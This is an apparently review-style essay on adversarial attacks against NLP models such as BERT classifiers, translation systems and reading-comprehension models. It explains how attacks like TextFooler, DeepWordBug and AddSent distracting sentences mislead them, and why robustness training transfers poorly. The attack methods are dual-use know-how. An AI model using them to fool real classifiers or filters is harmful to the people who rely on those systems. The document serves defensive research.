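# Why training language models against one kind of rewording gave weak protection against others

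## How robustness training works and how transfer between attacks is measured

Adversarial robustness is a language model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input in a way that should not change that answer. Many models lack it. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give the example of a sentiment classifier, a program that labels reviews as positive or negative. This one, built on Google's language model BERT, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", it labelled the phrase negative with 100% confidence.

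The obvious remedy is to also train the model on the altered phrase, with the same label as the original. Researchers have done this since about 2017 with misspellings, synonyms and reworded sentences. It usually helps against the kind of change used in training, but the benefit against other kinds is much harder to predict. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) states the common view that the protection is mostly limited to the attacks used in training. Some experiments support this view and others do not, partly because researchers measure protection in different ways.

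### The four parts of an attack

An attack is an automatic procedure that changes an input until the model answers wrongly, using changes meant to keep the correct label the same. Morris and colleagues built a software library that assembles every attack from four parts. A goal function specifies what counts as success, usually any wrong label. A transformation proposes changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym from a thesaurus. Constraints reject proposals that seem likely to spoil the grammar or the meaning. A search method determines which proposals to try and in what order, querying the model as it runs.

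TextFooler, the attack that produced the "spotless" example, first ranks the words in a sentence by importance. It does this by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the model's confidence in the right label changes. It then tries replacements for each word, starting with the most important. It finds them in a table of word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words), adjusted so that antonyms lie far apart. TextFooler keeps a replacement only if its vector is close to the original word's, its part of speech matches, and a separate neural network scores the new sentence as similar enough to the old one.

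Two attacks with different names may share most of their parts, which makes transfer between them less informative. TextFooler and an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm take replacements from the same kind of adjusted word vectors and differ mainly in how they search. PWWS ranks words and replaces them greedily, much as TextFooler does, but draws its synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. DeepWordBug also searches greedily, but it inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes characters. If training against TextFooler protects a model against the genetic attack, that is weak evidence of general invariance. Protection against DeepWordBug would be much stronger evidence.

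### The main families

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lists four kinds of alteration that earlier work had found to reduce accuracy: typos, swaps of similar words, paraphrases and added distracting text. Character edits imitate typing errors. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "place" becoming "plcae". Word-substitution attacks replace single words with supposed synonyms and keep the word order. Jia and colleagues give the example of a review in which "best" becomes "better", "made" becomes "delivered" and "films" becomes "movies".

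Paraphrase attacks rewrite the whole sentence, for instance by translating it into another language and back (back-translation). Li and colleagues observe that attackers seldom use them, because accurate paraphrases are hard to generate automatically. The difficulty reflects a general difference between text and images, since an image can be changed imperceptibly but any change to a text is visible. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* therefore sorts attacks by whether they aim to keep the text similar in looks (by changing a few letters) or in meaning (by using a paraphrase or synonym).

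Added text exploits a different fault. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to paragraphs from a reading test that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph names John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model answered Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published models, such sentences cut the average score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 75% to 36%.

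Jia and Liang call this fault overstability: the model treats sentences with different meanings as if they meant the same thing. The classifier that failed on "spotless" has the opposite fault, oversensitivity. There is little reason to expect that fixing oversensitivity would also fix overstability. Training a model to ignore small differences in wording might even make it more vulnerable to distracting text.

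### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower the average loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y of the input x. Robustness training, which is any training meant to keep the answer unchanged under label-preserving alterations, also needs an invariance set S(x). This set contains all the altered versions of x that the model should treat like x. Adversarial training, in its ideal form, minimises the average over the training data of

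L(θ, x, y) + α · max L(θ, x′, y), where the maximum runs over all x′ in S(x).

The weight α determines how much the worst altered version counts relative to the original. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, set it to 1. Text of ordinary length has too many altered versions to compute the maximum by trying them all, so training uses an attack instead. The attack runs against the current model and returns an x′ that the model gets wrong, and the model is trained on that x′. The result therefore depends on both S(x) and which members of S(x) the attack tends to find.

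Yoo and Qi train the model for one pass over the original data, then for three adversarial passes. Before each adversarial pass, they shuffle the data and run the attack until they have altered versions amounting to 20% of the training set, which they add to the originals. They generate these versions in advance because attacks on text typically run other neural networks alongside the model, and training and attacking at the same time would exhaust the graphics processor's memory. Morris and colleagues describe a procedure that replaces the originals with altered texts and regenerates those texts periodically as the model's weaknesses change. Embedding-space training makes small changes to the word vectors and produces no altered text.

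Plain data augmentation also trains on altered texts, but it chooses them without using the model. For their augmentation baseline, Jia and colleagues added four random members of S(x) for each training example. This lowers the loss on a typical altered version, while adversarial training targets the version with the highest current loss. Yoo and Qi describe adversarial training as augmentation with "hard" examples, which is a fair description as long as it's understood that the hard examples change as the model learns.

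The choice of examples matters because S(x) is too large to check in full. If a sentence has 20 words and each has 5 acceptable substitutes, every position offers 6 choices, counting the original word, and S(x) has 6²⁰ members, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Checking them all at a million per second would take more than a century. Film reviews are longer, and Jia and colleagues report a median of 10³¹ possible versions per review in the IMDB collection.

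None of those 3.7 × 10¹⁵ versions reorders the sentence, adds a word or drops one. Word substitution can turn "Perfect performance by the actor" into "Spotless performance by the actor", but not into "The actor performed perfectly". An invariance set can therefore be very large and still cover few kinds of rewording, and for transfer the range of kinds matters more than the number of versions.

### Measures of success

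TextAttack gives an example in which DeepWordBug attacked an LSTM (an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word) on 200 film reviews. Before the attack, the model classified 157 reviews correctly, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The attack turned 128 of those 157 answers wrong, so its attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that it turned wrong, was 81.5%. The model still classified 29 of the 200 reviews correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5%.

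Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. Robustness training can improve one of these two measures while worsening the other. Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 80% and an attack succeeds 75% of the time, so the model gets 20% of all inputs right under attack. If training lowers the success rate to 70% but also lowers clean accuracy to 60%, the model gets only 18% right under attack. Li and colleagues define the success rate differently, dividing the number of successful attacks by the size of the whole test set, which would turn the 81.5% above into 64%.

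Neither figure proves that a model is robust on the inputs that survive an attack, because the attack searches only a tiny part of S(x) and a better search might find a version that fools the model. Jia and colleagues therefore treat accuracy under a search attack as an upper bound on true robustness. A related measure is the effort an attack requires. For attacks that swap words or characters, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) relies mainly on the number of edits a successful attack needs.

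### The cross-attack table

To measure the transfer of robustness, researchers train one model against each attack and then run every attack against every model. The results fill a cross-attack table, with a row for each attack trained against and a column for each attack tested. With two attacks, A and B, and accuracy in each cell, it looks like this:

| Model | No attack | Attack A | Attack B |
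|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness training | Clean accuracy | Baseline for A | Baseline for B |
| Trained against A | Clean accuracy after training | Protection against A itself | Transfer from A to B |
| Trained against B | Clean accuracy after training | Transfer from B to A | Protection against B itself |

It is safe to compare results down a column, from the baseline to the trained models, but not along a row, because that mixes the model's robustness with the strength of the attacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) met this problem with images in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They tested 32 attacks of five types, each at several strengths, and showed that a badly chosen range of strengths makes some types look more powerful than they are. They also found that transfer can be negative. Training against strong elastic distortions, which bend an image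 as if it were printed on rubber, generally improved accuracy against strong distortions of that type and reduced it against every other type.

Kang and colleagues could adjust a numerical strength setting for each type of attack and look for comparable ranges. Text attacks are harder to compare because one may limit how many letters can change and another how much the sentence vector can change, with no natural way to convert between the two limits.

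Experiments also need to control for the amount of training, since a model that trains on altered texts often trains on more texts. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compares each adversarially trained model with one trained on the same number of extra, unaltered rows, so any difference between the two comes from the alterations.

A cross-attack table measures transfer of robustness, which requires running each attack afresh so that it can search for changes that fool the newly trained model. This differs from what Li and colleagues call adversarial transferability, the tendency of inputs altered to fool one model to fool other models too, which is tested with a fixed collection of altered inputs. Yoo and Qi ran both tests on a BERT model trained against their own word-substitution attack, A2T. On IMDB, the model correctly classified 94% of stored TextFooler inputs that had fooled an ordinarily trained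 BERT. But when TextFooler was run afresh against the trained model, it found changes that fooled the model in 66% of its attempts.

### Three explanations for weak transfer

When a model gains a lot against the attack it trained on but little against another, one possible cause is an attack artifact, an incidental regularity in the attack's output that the model learned instead of the intended invariance. For example, if the distracting sentence always comes last, a model can learn to ignore last sentences. If this explanation is right, protection should fail when the incidental feature changes but the kind of alteration stays the same, as when the distracting sentence moves to the front. Performance on unaltered texts may also suffer, because the model would ignore their last sentences too.

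Another possible explanation is that the model learned exactly what its training examples demonstrated, but the invariance set was too narrow. If so, the gains should hold for rewordings within the set, even when a new attack searches it differently, but not for rewordings outside it. Widening the set should extend the gains. This explanation is also consistent with large transfer between attacks that draw on similar synonyms, because their sets overlap.

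The remaining possibility is that the architecture, the basic design of the network, cannot learn the wider invariance. In that case, training on every kind of alteration at once would still fail, or another architecture would succeed on the same data. The success of another architecture would be stronger evidence, because a single network can fail for other reasons, such as too few examples or poor optimisation.

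Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, devised a test along these lines. They took models that did poorly on a specially built test set, trained them briefly on a few examples of it, and measured them again on both the special and the original tests. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Three patterns emerged:

- On sentences with the irrelevant words "and true is true" tacked on, 100 examples closed over 90% of the performance gap for one model, and its original performance held up. Liu and colleagues infer a gap in the original training data.
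- On misspelled sentences the extra training barely helped, even for a version of the model that read individual characters. They take this as a weakness of the model.
- On sentences about quantities the gap closed completely, but performance on the original test fell. Three simple rules could score above 80% on that special test, so the model had probably picked up similar rules and no arithmetic.

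Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, point out that a model may close the gap by overfitting to cues in the special examples, and that a test drawn from the same source would not reveal this. They therefore varied the training and test data separately, for instance by using different ranges of numbers in each. A BERT model that had learned to compare numbers in one range failed to generalise to others.

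*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compares two BERT spam filters, one trained only against inserted characters and the other against the full range of attacks. On five unseen attacks of the same class as inserted characters, the narrowly trained filter came within 2.3 points of the broadly trained one. On homoglyphs, which are look-alike characters from other alphabets, it fell 19.8 points short. The narrow range of changes it was trained to ignore could explain this larger gap, but architecture could not, since both filters use BERT.

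*Antares-Smaug* found that training against one kind of inserted sentence weakened other inserted-sentence attacks almost as much as the one used in training. It concludes that protection transfers between attacks that share a surface form, in this case a sentence in the text that names an answer option. This result is harder to interpret because the model may have learned to ignore planted answers in general, which would be useful, or may just as well have learned to distrust any sentence that names an option, which would be an artifact. Only tests on honest texts that happen to name the right option could distinguish these explanations.

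In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, training against inserted content typically gave weaker protection against word and character swaps than against insertions. The protection carried over to swaps more strongly in reward models, which score the quality of answers, than in the other scoring models. But reward models do a different job, so this difference alone does not show that architecture is the cause.

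## Misspellings in machine translation

One of the first tables of this kind for text comes from machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained translation models on one kind of misspelling at a time and tested them on the others. They inserted the misspellings without checking which ones hurt the model, so by the definitions above this was data augmentation, although they call it black-box adversarial training. When protection fails to carry over in their results, the cause therefore cannot be an attack that adapts to the newly trained model.

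### Five kinds of misspelling

Belinkov and Bisk generated four kinds of misspelling by rule. A swap exchanges two neighbouring letters inside a word, so "noise" becomes "nosie". A middle scramble shuffles all the letters except the first and last ("nisoe"), and a full scramble shuffles every letter ("iones"). A keyboard typo replaces one letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard ("noide").

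For the remaining kind, natural errors, Belinkov and Bisk collected misspellings made by people. The French ones came from Wikipedia edits, the German ones from Wikipedia and language learners, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native writers. They then replaced every word that had a recorded misspelling, which changed between 40% and 51% of the words in the test texts.

The tests covered three systems that translate into English. Nematus reads text in subwords, which are frequent fragments of words, while char2char reads single characters. The third, charCNN, builds a representation of each word from its characters. BLEU measured translation quality on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores for translations that shared more short word sequences with a human translation.

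Without robustness training, all three systems did badly on misspelled text. On French, charCNN fell from 42.54 on clean text to 10.52 on swaps and 1.71 on full scrambles. On German, Nematus fell from 34.22 to 0.61 on keyboard typos. When Belinkov and Bisk ran text with natural errors through Google's spell-checker before Google Translate, the French score rose from 16.7 to 21.4, still far below the 43.3 for clean text, and the Czech score fell slightly.

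### A model that ignores letter order

All three systems depend on the order of letters, so Belinkov and Bisk built another that does not. Their meanChar model represents a word by the average of its characters' vectors. "Noise", "nosie" and "iones" all have the same average, so the model cannot tell them apart, and its score on scrambled text equals its score on clean text by construction. These are its BLEU scores for French:

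| Training text | Clean or scrambled | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.26 | 4.27 | 12.58 |
| Typos | 31.88 | 29.75 | 13.16 |
| Natural errors | 26.94 | 5.30 | 27.49 |
| Typos and natural errors | 31.30 | 26.94 | 24.24 |
| Full scrambles, typos and natural errors | 3.10 | 3.28 | 2.76 |

The design gives complete protection against scrambling, but it scores about 8 points lower than charCNN on clean French. It does not give the same protection against other misspellings. Training on typos added 25 points on typos but less than 1 on natural errors, while training on natural errors added 15 points on natural errors but only 1 on typos. Training on both kept most of both gains.

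The scores in the last row collapse, and even the score on clean text falls to about 3. This is odd because a scrambled sentence and a clean one are identical to meanChar, so adding scrambles to the mixture amounts to adding clean text, which should be harmless. For the same reason, letter order cannot explain the collapse.

The German results are also erratic, but in the opposite direction. The model scored 8.84 on typos after training on typos alone, but 22.41 when the training text also included scrambles. The most likely explanation is that some of the training runs went wrong. Repeating the runs from different random starting points could test this. The collapse is therefore poor evidence that the architecture cannot learn three kinds of noise.

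### What charCNN learned from each kind

charCNN gives every character a vector of 25 numbers. A filter, which is a grid of learned weights, covers six neighbouring characters at a time, multiplies their vectors by its weights and adds up the results. The filter slides along the word, and the model keeps only its strongest response. A thousand filters produce a thousand numbers, which represent the word in the rest of the model.

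Belinkov and Bisk replaced the training text with a misspelled version of the same length, so every row below reflects the same amount of training text. The scores are again BLEU for French:

| Training text | Clean | Swaps | Middle scrambles | Full scrambles | Typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swaps | 39.01 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
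| Middle scrambles | 42.46 | 42.19 | 42.17 | 3.36 | 6.20 | 18.22 |
| Full scrambles | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Typos | 38.49 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Full scrambles and typos | 39.23 | 38.85 | 38.89 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| Full scrambles, typos and natural errors | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

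Among the three kinds of reordering, protection carries over from the larger invariance set to the smaller. Every swap is a possible middle scramble, and every middle scramble is a possible full scramble. Training on full scrambles therefore protected the model against all three, while training on swaps did not protect it against full scrambles. Swap training did help a good deal with middle scrambles, but the two sets overlap heavily in short words. In a four-letter word, the only way to rearrange the middle is to swap its two middle letters.

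Training on reordering, typos or natural errors gave almost no protection against the other two, and sometimes lowered scores on them. Training on fully scrambled words cut the score on typos from 8.26 to 3.11. A model that has learned to ignore letter order can identify a word only by the letters it contains, and typos change those letters. meanChar, which ignores letter order by design, was similarly weak on typos.

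Training on one kind of misspelling does sometimes protect against others. Earlier the same year, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, ran a similar experiment on English tagging, the task of labelling each word with its part of speech and grammatical features. Training on random letter replacements also improved accuracy on swaps and scrambles, but training on swaps slightly reduced accuracy on replacements. Each letter had a 10% chance of being replaced, and the replacement could be any character. This variety may teach a model more than replacing one letter per word with a neighbouring key.

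For the mixtures, Belinkov and Bisk picked a kind of noise at random for each sentence. The model trained on all three kinds scored 3 to 5 points lower on each kind than the model trained only on that kind, but it had the best average of any model. charCNN could evidently learn several invariances at once, which is surprising because its filters respond to letter order.

To explain this, Belinkov and Bisk proposed that a filter can ignore letter order. If its weights are equal at all six positions, it just adds up the letters it covers. They speculated that some filters learn to do this while others learn specific letter patterns. To check, they measured how much the weights varied across positions. The weights varied least after training on full scrambles, much more after training on typos or natural errors, and an intermediate amount after training on the mixture.

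So the model trained on scrambles had learned something close to meanChar. The evidence that different filters in the mixed model specialised in different kinds of noise is weaker, because Belinkov and Bisk averaged over all 1,000 filters. A mix of flat and uneven filters would give an intermediate average, but so would 1,000 moderately flat ones.

### Errors that people make

No mixture of synthetic noise in training helped models much with natural errors. The best French score without natural errors in training was 18.71, compared with 17.42 for a model with no robustness training. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand to find out why. About 34% reflected pronunciation, such as "Tud" for "Tut", which sound alike in German, and 32% left out a letter, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". None of the four kinds of synthetic noise changes the length of a word, so none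 of them can leave out a letter. Belinkov and Bisk concluded that generating good synthetic errors would probably require explicit knowledge of phonetics and grammar.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, did much better without any such knowledge. They edited words at random by deleting, inserting or substituting a letter, or by swapping two neighbouring letters. Each of the four edits affected 10% of the words in the training text, leaving 60% clean, and they made fresh edits on every pass through the data. Their model had a character encoder like charCNN's in front of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

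This training raised BLEU from 12.49 to 23.34 on German text with as many natural errors as the collection allowed. French rose from 11.48 to 19.43 and Czech from 16.64 to 18.91, and scores on clean text changed by less than a point. The benefit shrinks when errors are rare. With misspellings in about 2% of German words, the gain was only 0.22 points, according to the preprint by Karpukhin and colleagues.

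They then varied the edits to see which ones mattered, again on German with the maximum of natural errors:

| Edit | BLEU with this edit alone | BLEU with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

The score was 12.49 with no noise and 23.34 with all four edits. Deletions clearly helped the most, followed by insertions. The right column is the better guide, because the models in the left column trained on 90% clean text, so their scores understate what each edit can do. Leaving out deletions lowered the score by more than 8 points, while leaving out swaps barely changed it. In the preprint, Karpukhin and colleagues conjecture that deletions and insertions matter because they change the distances between letters, which forces the character encoder to handle letters in unexpected positions.

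An earlier experiment complicates this account. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, trained a charCNN model on the same four random edits, in the proportions found among natural errors, and gained rather little. They also tried real adversarial training, which used the model's gradients (the direction each change would move the loss) to pick the most damaging edit for every word.

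The starting scores differ between the papers, so a fairer comparison is the share of the loss that training recovered. If natural errors cost a model 20 points and training wins back 5, the share is 25%. Karpukhin and colleagues report this figure, and for the other two papers it follows from their BLEU scores:

| Training noise | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scrambles and typos (Belinkov and Bisk) | 5% | 8% | −9% |
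| Four random edits (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | 13% | 20% | 5% |
| The four edits chosen by gradient (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | 24% | 31% | 16% |
| Four random edits (Karpukhin and colleagues) | 28% | 50% | 21% |

Deletions and insertions seem to help in both later papers, but they cannot explain the gap between the two rows of random edits. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a recurrent network, which reads the sentence word by word, while Karpukhin and colleagues used a transformer. The papers may also differ in how much of the training text stayed clean and how often the errors changed. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) still called it an open question whether training on synthetic noise helps with natural errors.

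Training charCNN on natural errors raised its French score on such errors to 36.00, but that figure probably overstates the benefit. Belinkov and Bisk drew the errors for training and testing from the same list, which for German covered only 1,344 words. They report that the share of test words unseen in training was about the same as for clean text, so most of the misspelled forms must have appeared in training.

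Karpukhin and colleagues split the list, trained on one part and tested on the other. They found that this worked about as well as training without noise, though they don't give the scores. They suggest that the natural errors were too uniform to make the model generalise.

The clean-text scores fit this reading. charCNN lost almost 14 points on clean French after training on natural errors, compared with 4 after training on typos. Both procedures hid correct spellings from the model, but typos vary at random, while a listed word has only two or three recorded misspellings. The fixed list of misspellings is an attack artifact, because a model can memorize them as if they were new vocabulary, which makes the correct spelling unfamiliar.

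### Narrow training or a limited architecture

The strongest evidence that training on a narrow range of edits caused the weak transfer is the experiment in which Karpukhin and colleagues left out one edit at a time. With the same architecture and test, adding deletions to the other three edits raised BLEU from 14.96 to 23.34. Their count of how many natural errors a single edit can reproduce mostly supports this explanation. The four edits cover about 66% of the German errors and 36% of the French ones, and recovery was higher for German. Swaps cover only 6% of the German errors and even fewer of the French and Czech ones, which helps explain why so much reordering in the 2017 experiment helped so little.

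Czech is the exception. The edits cover about 55% of its errors, but the model recovered only 21% of the loss. Most of the covered errors are substitutions, and Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that random substitutions imitate real ones badly. Writers confuse particular letters, such as "z" and "s", rather than choosing from the whole alphabet.

The benefit also did not extend beyond misspellings. On Reddit posts, the same training raised BLEU by half a point in one direction of translation and lowered it by half a point in the other. These posts contain few misspellings, but they have other oddities, such as new words, emoticons and shortened forms like "catho" for "catholique".

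The success of charCNN with three kinds of noise at once counts against the architecture explanation. Heigold and colleagues argue more generally that a large enough neural network can approximate any function, so the difficulty lies in how to train it. This shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The argument also assumes that the input still carries the necessary information, whereas meanChar could not distinguish two anagrams however it was trained.

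Architecture affects how much a model gains from the same examples. Heigold and colleagues trained two German–English systems on an identical mixture of clean and misspelled sentences. On scrambled text, the subword system's score rose from 3.6 to 9.4, and the character system's rose from 5.4 to 20.0. A scrambled word keeps the same characters but breaks into quite different subwords. In their tagging experiment, however, replacing a convolutional word encoder with a recurrent one made little difference.

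Later translation models further weaken the case for special architectures. Peters and Martins compared a small English–French system with the large multilingual model NLLB. Both are transformers that read subwords, neither had special robustness training, and they translate clean text about equally well. With a swap in every word, the small system would lose an estimated 71 points on COMET, a measure of translation quality, and NLLB only 22. Size alone does not explain the difference, since another multilingual model, about as large as a smaller version of NLLB, lost nearly as much as the small system. Peters and Martins leave the cause open. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* that realistic typos still lowered performance across the three families of open language models they tested.

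## Shortcuts learned from adversarial training data

The translation model that memorized a fixed list of misspellings had probably learned an artifact of the attack, but the evidence was indirect. The evidence is clearer in reading comprehension, where researchers changed incidental features of an attack one at a time and measured how much protection disappeared. Those experiments added sentences to a text, and related experiments on natural language inference used specially built test sets. Both show that models can learn shortcuts from altered training data, but neither involved paraphrase, so they do not show that this happens when an attack rewords a sentence. For word substitutions, researchers have found regularities that a model could exploit, but this does not show that models do so.

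### Distracting sentences at the end of a paragraph

Jia and Liang built their distracting sentences in four steps. First, a program changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms and swapping names and numbers for similar ones. In "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". The program then picks a fake answer of the same type as the true one, here "Central Park", from a list with one for each of 26 types. About 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

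The full AddSent attack places each approved version at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that lowers the model's score the most. In 96.6% of its successes against the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, the wrong answer came from the added sentence. A model that could recognise that sentence by any means would therefore avoid nearly all of these errors. Recognising it is easy because it always comes last and its fake answer comes from a short list. Whenever the true answer is a person, for example, the fake one is "Jeff Dean".

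Running the full attack on every training example would have cost too much, so Jia and Liang trained on the raw sentences from the first three steps. They retrained BiDAF, one of the published reading models, on the original examples and the altered ones together, and trained a second copy on the originals alone. They then tested both on AddSent and on a variant, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor first and uses other fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" for a person. The scores are F1, the measure of overlap with the correct answer:

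| Test | Trained on originals | Trained on originals and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Robustness training raised the AddSent score by almost 36 points and the AddSentMod score by 5. The model without this training did equally badly on both, so AddSentMod is no harder in itself. Jia and Liang concluded that the retrained model had just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

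The retrained model may have learned to ignore a last sentence only when that sentence closely resembles the question or contains a familiar fake answer. If it ignored every last sentence, it would miss every question answered there, yet its score on unaltered paragraphs fell by only 0.7 points. The training mixture would have favored the narrower rule because it still included original paragraphs that end with the true answer. Comparing the model's scores on questions answered in the last sentence and questions answered elsewhere would settle which rule it learned.

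### Varying the position and the fake answers

Because AddSentMod changes two features at once, it cannot show how much each one mattered. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated them. They used a stronger descendant of BiDAF and made altered paragraphs 20% of its training data. Their own training method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place and draws the fake answer from all the answers of the right type in the training set. They compared it with AddSent training on five tests, again scored by F1:

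| Training data | Unaltered | Distractor last | Distractor first | Random place | First, with new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The distractor's position mattered much more than the choice of fake answers. Moving the distractor from the end to the beginning lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by almost 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5. Training with AddSentDiverse removed both weaknesses. On the last test, AddSentMod, the distractor lowered the ordinary model's score by about 43 points compared with unaltered text. AddSent training recovered 11% of that loss, and AddSentDiverse training recovered 82%.

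The repaired model did slightly worse than the AddSent-trained model on AddSent itself, as would be expected if AddSent training had taught a shortcut that works only against that attack.

Wang and Bansal also predicted how the bias would vary with the distractor's position in training. Their model reads a paragraph in both directions, so it can register how far a sentence is from the beginning and from the end. If it learns where distractors usually appear, training with the distractor always third should protect it slightly better against distractors at the end of a paragraph than at the beginning. Training with the distractor always sixth should make that difference large, because paragraphs in this dataset typically have only three to seven sentences. The results matched both predictions. After third-place training, the model scored 75.47 with the distractor last and 72.79 with it first.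 After sixth-place training, the scores were 77.73 and 64.42.

However, the models learned more than the distractors' position. A model trained with distractors only at the beginning scored 60.22 when they came at the end, 18 points above the ordinary model. Training with distractors at the end gained 37 points on the same test, so about half the benefit carried over. When a model trained with distractors at the end was tested with them at the beginning, only about a quarter of the benefit carried over.

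After AddSentDiverse training, distractors still lowered the model's score by about 6.5 points. Wang and Bansal suspected that the model's inputs were limiting it, since word vectors are poor at distinguishing a word from its antonym. They used WordNet to mark each word in the question or paragraph that had a synonym or antonym in the other text. This raised the adversarially trained model's AddSent score from 76.95 to 78.91. They report that the marks help only alongside adversarial training, but the ordinary model gained about as much, from 42.45 to 44.60. The diverse training data raised the score far more, by more than 34 points with or without the marks.

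All of these tests use distractors built with the AddSent recipe, which combines an altered copy of the question with a fake answer. The repaired model may have learned to check whether a sentence answers the question, or to spot near-copies of the question. Another of Jia and Liang's attacks, AddAny, could help distinguish these possibilities. It adds ten words of gibberish, chosen from common words and words in the question, and it cut the average score of their four main models to 6.7. Wang and Bansal did not include AddAny in their comparison.

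### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Jia and Liang found the failure on AddSentMod only because they built a second attack. Inoculation by fine-tuning, the brief extra training that Liu and colleagues devised, needs only one special test set. If the gap between scores on the original and special test sets closes, they infer that the training data lacked the relevant examples. If the gap stays open, they infer a weakness in the model. If the original score falls, they infer that the two datasets conflict, for example because one has a different balance of labels or contains an artifact that the other lacks.

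Distracting sentences produced such a conflict. With 400 examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap but lost 7% on the original test, and a second reading model behaved similarly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models exploited the fixed position of the distractor. The loss is much larger than the 0.7 points in Jia and Liang's experiment, probably because Jia and Liang retrained their model on the full original dataset alongside the altered examples. Its training data therefore still included passages whose last sentence was useful.

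*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (Chen and Tanrikulu, 2024) later tested the role of position directly. Chen and Tanrikulu inoculated a small transformer with 700 examples, then shuffled the sentences of each test paragraph so that the distractor could appear anywhere. The gain was 10.3 points with the distractor at the end and 4.9 after shuffling. When they trained instead on the 500 examples on which the model's answers had varied most during training, the gains rose to 12.4 and 7.0. The model still depended on position, however, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions, fell more than with the 700 examples.

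The gain that remained after shuffling may also be overstated. Chen and Tanrikulu took their training examples from the same 1,787-example challenge set they used for scoring, and they describe no separate test portion. A model that had memorized the answers would score well on those questions in any sentence order. But memorization would not explain why shuffling removed so much of the gain, a result that agrees with the earlier experiments.

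The three simple rules that work on the numerical test set of Liu and colleagues show how a different kind of shortcut arises. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, which may follow from it (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). The rules give the right label for 82% of the 7,596 examples:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction.
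2. If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer neutral.
3. Otherwise, answer entailment.

None of the rules depends on a number. The second rule is right for 95% of the examples it covers, but it would mislead a model on ordinary text, where "more than" in a hypothesis has no special connection with neutrality. This could explain why the original score fell.

A gap that remains after fine-tuning is harder to interpret than Liu and colleagues allow. They fine-tuned on at most 1,000 examples, so a model that failed to adapt may just have needed more. The gap remained for misspellings, yet charCNN had learned several kinds of misspelling when its entire training text contained them. The architectures and tasks differ, but the comparison shows why failure to learn from a few examples does not establish that a model is unable to learn.

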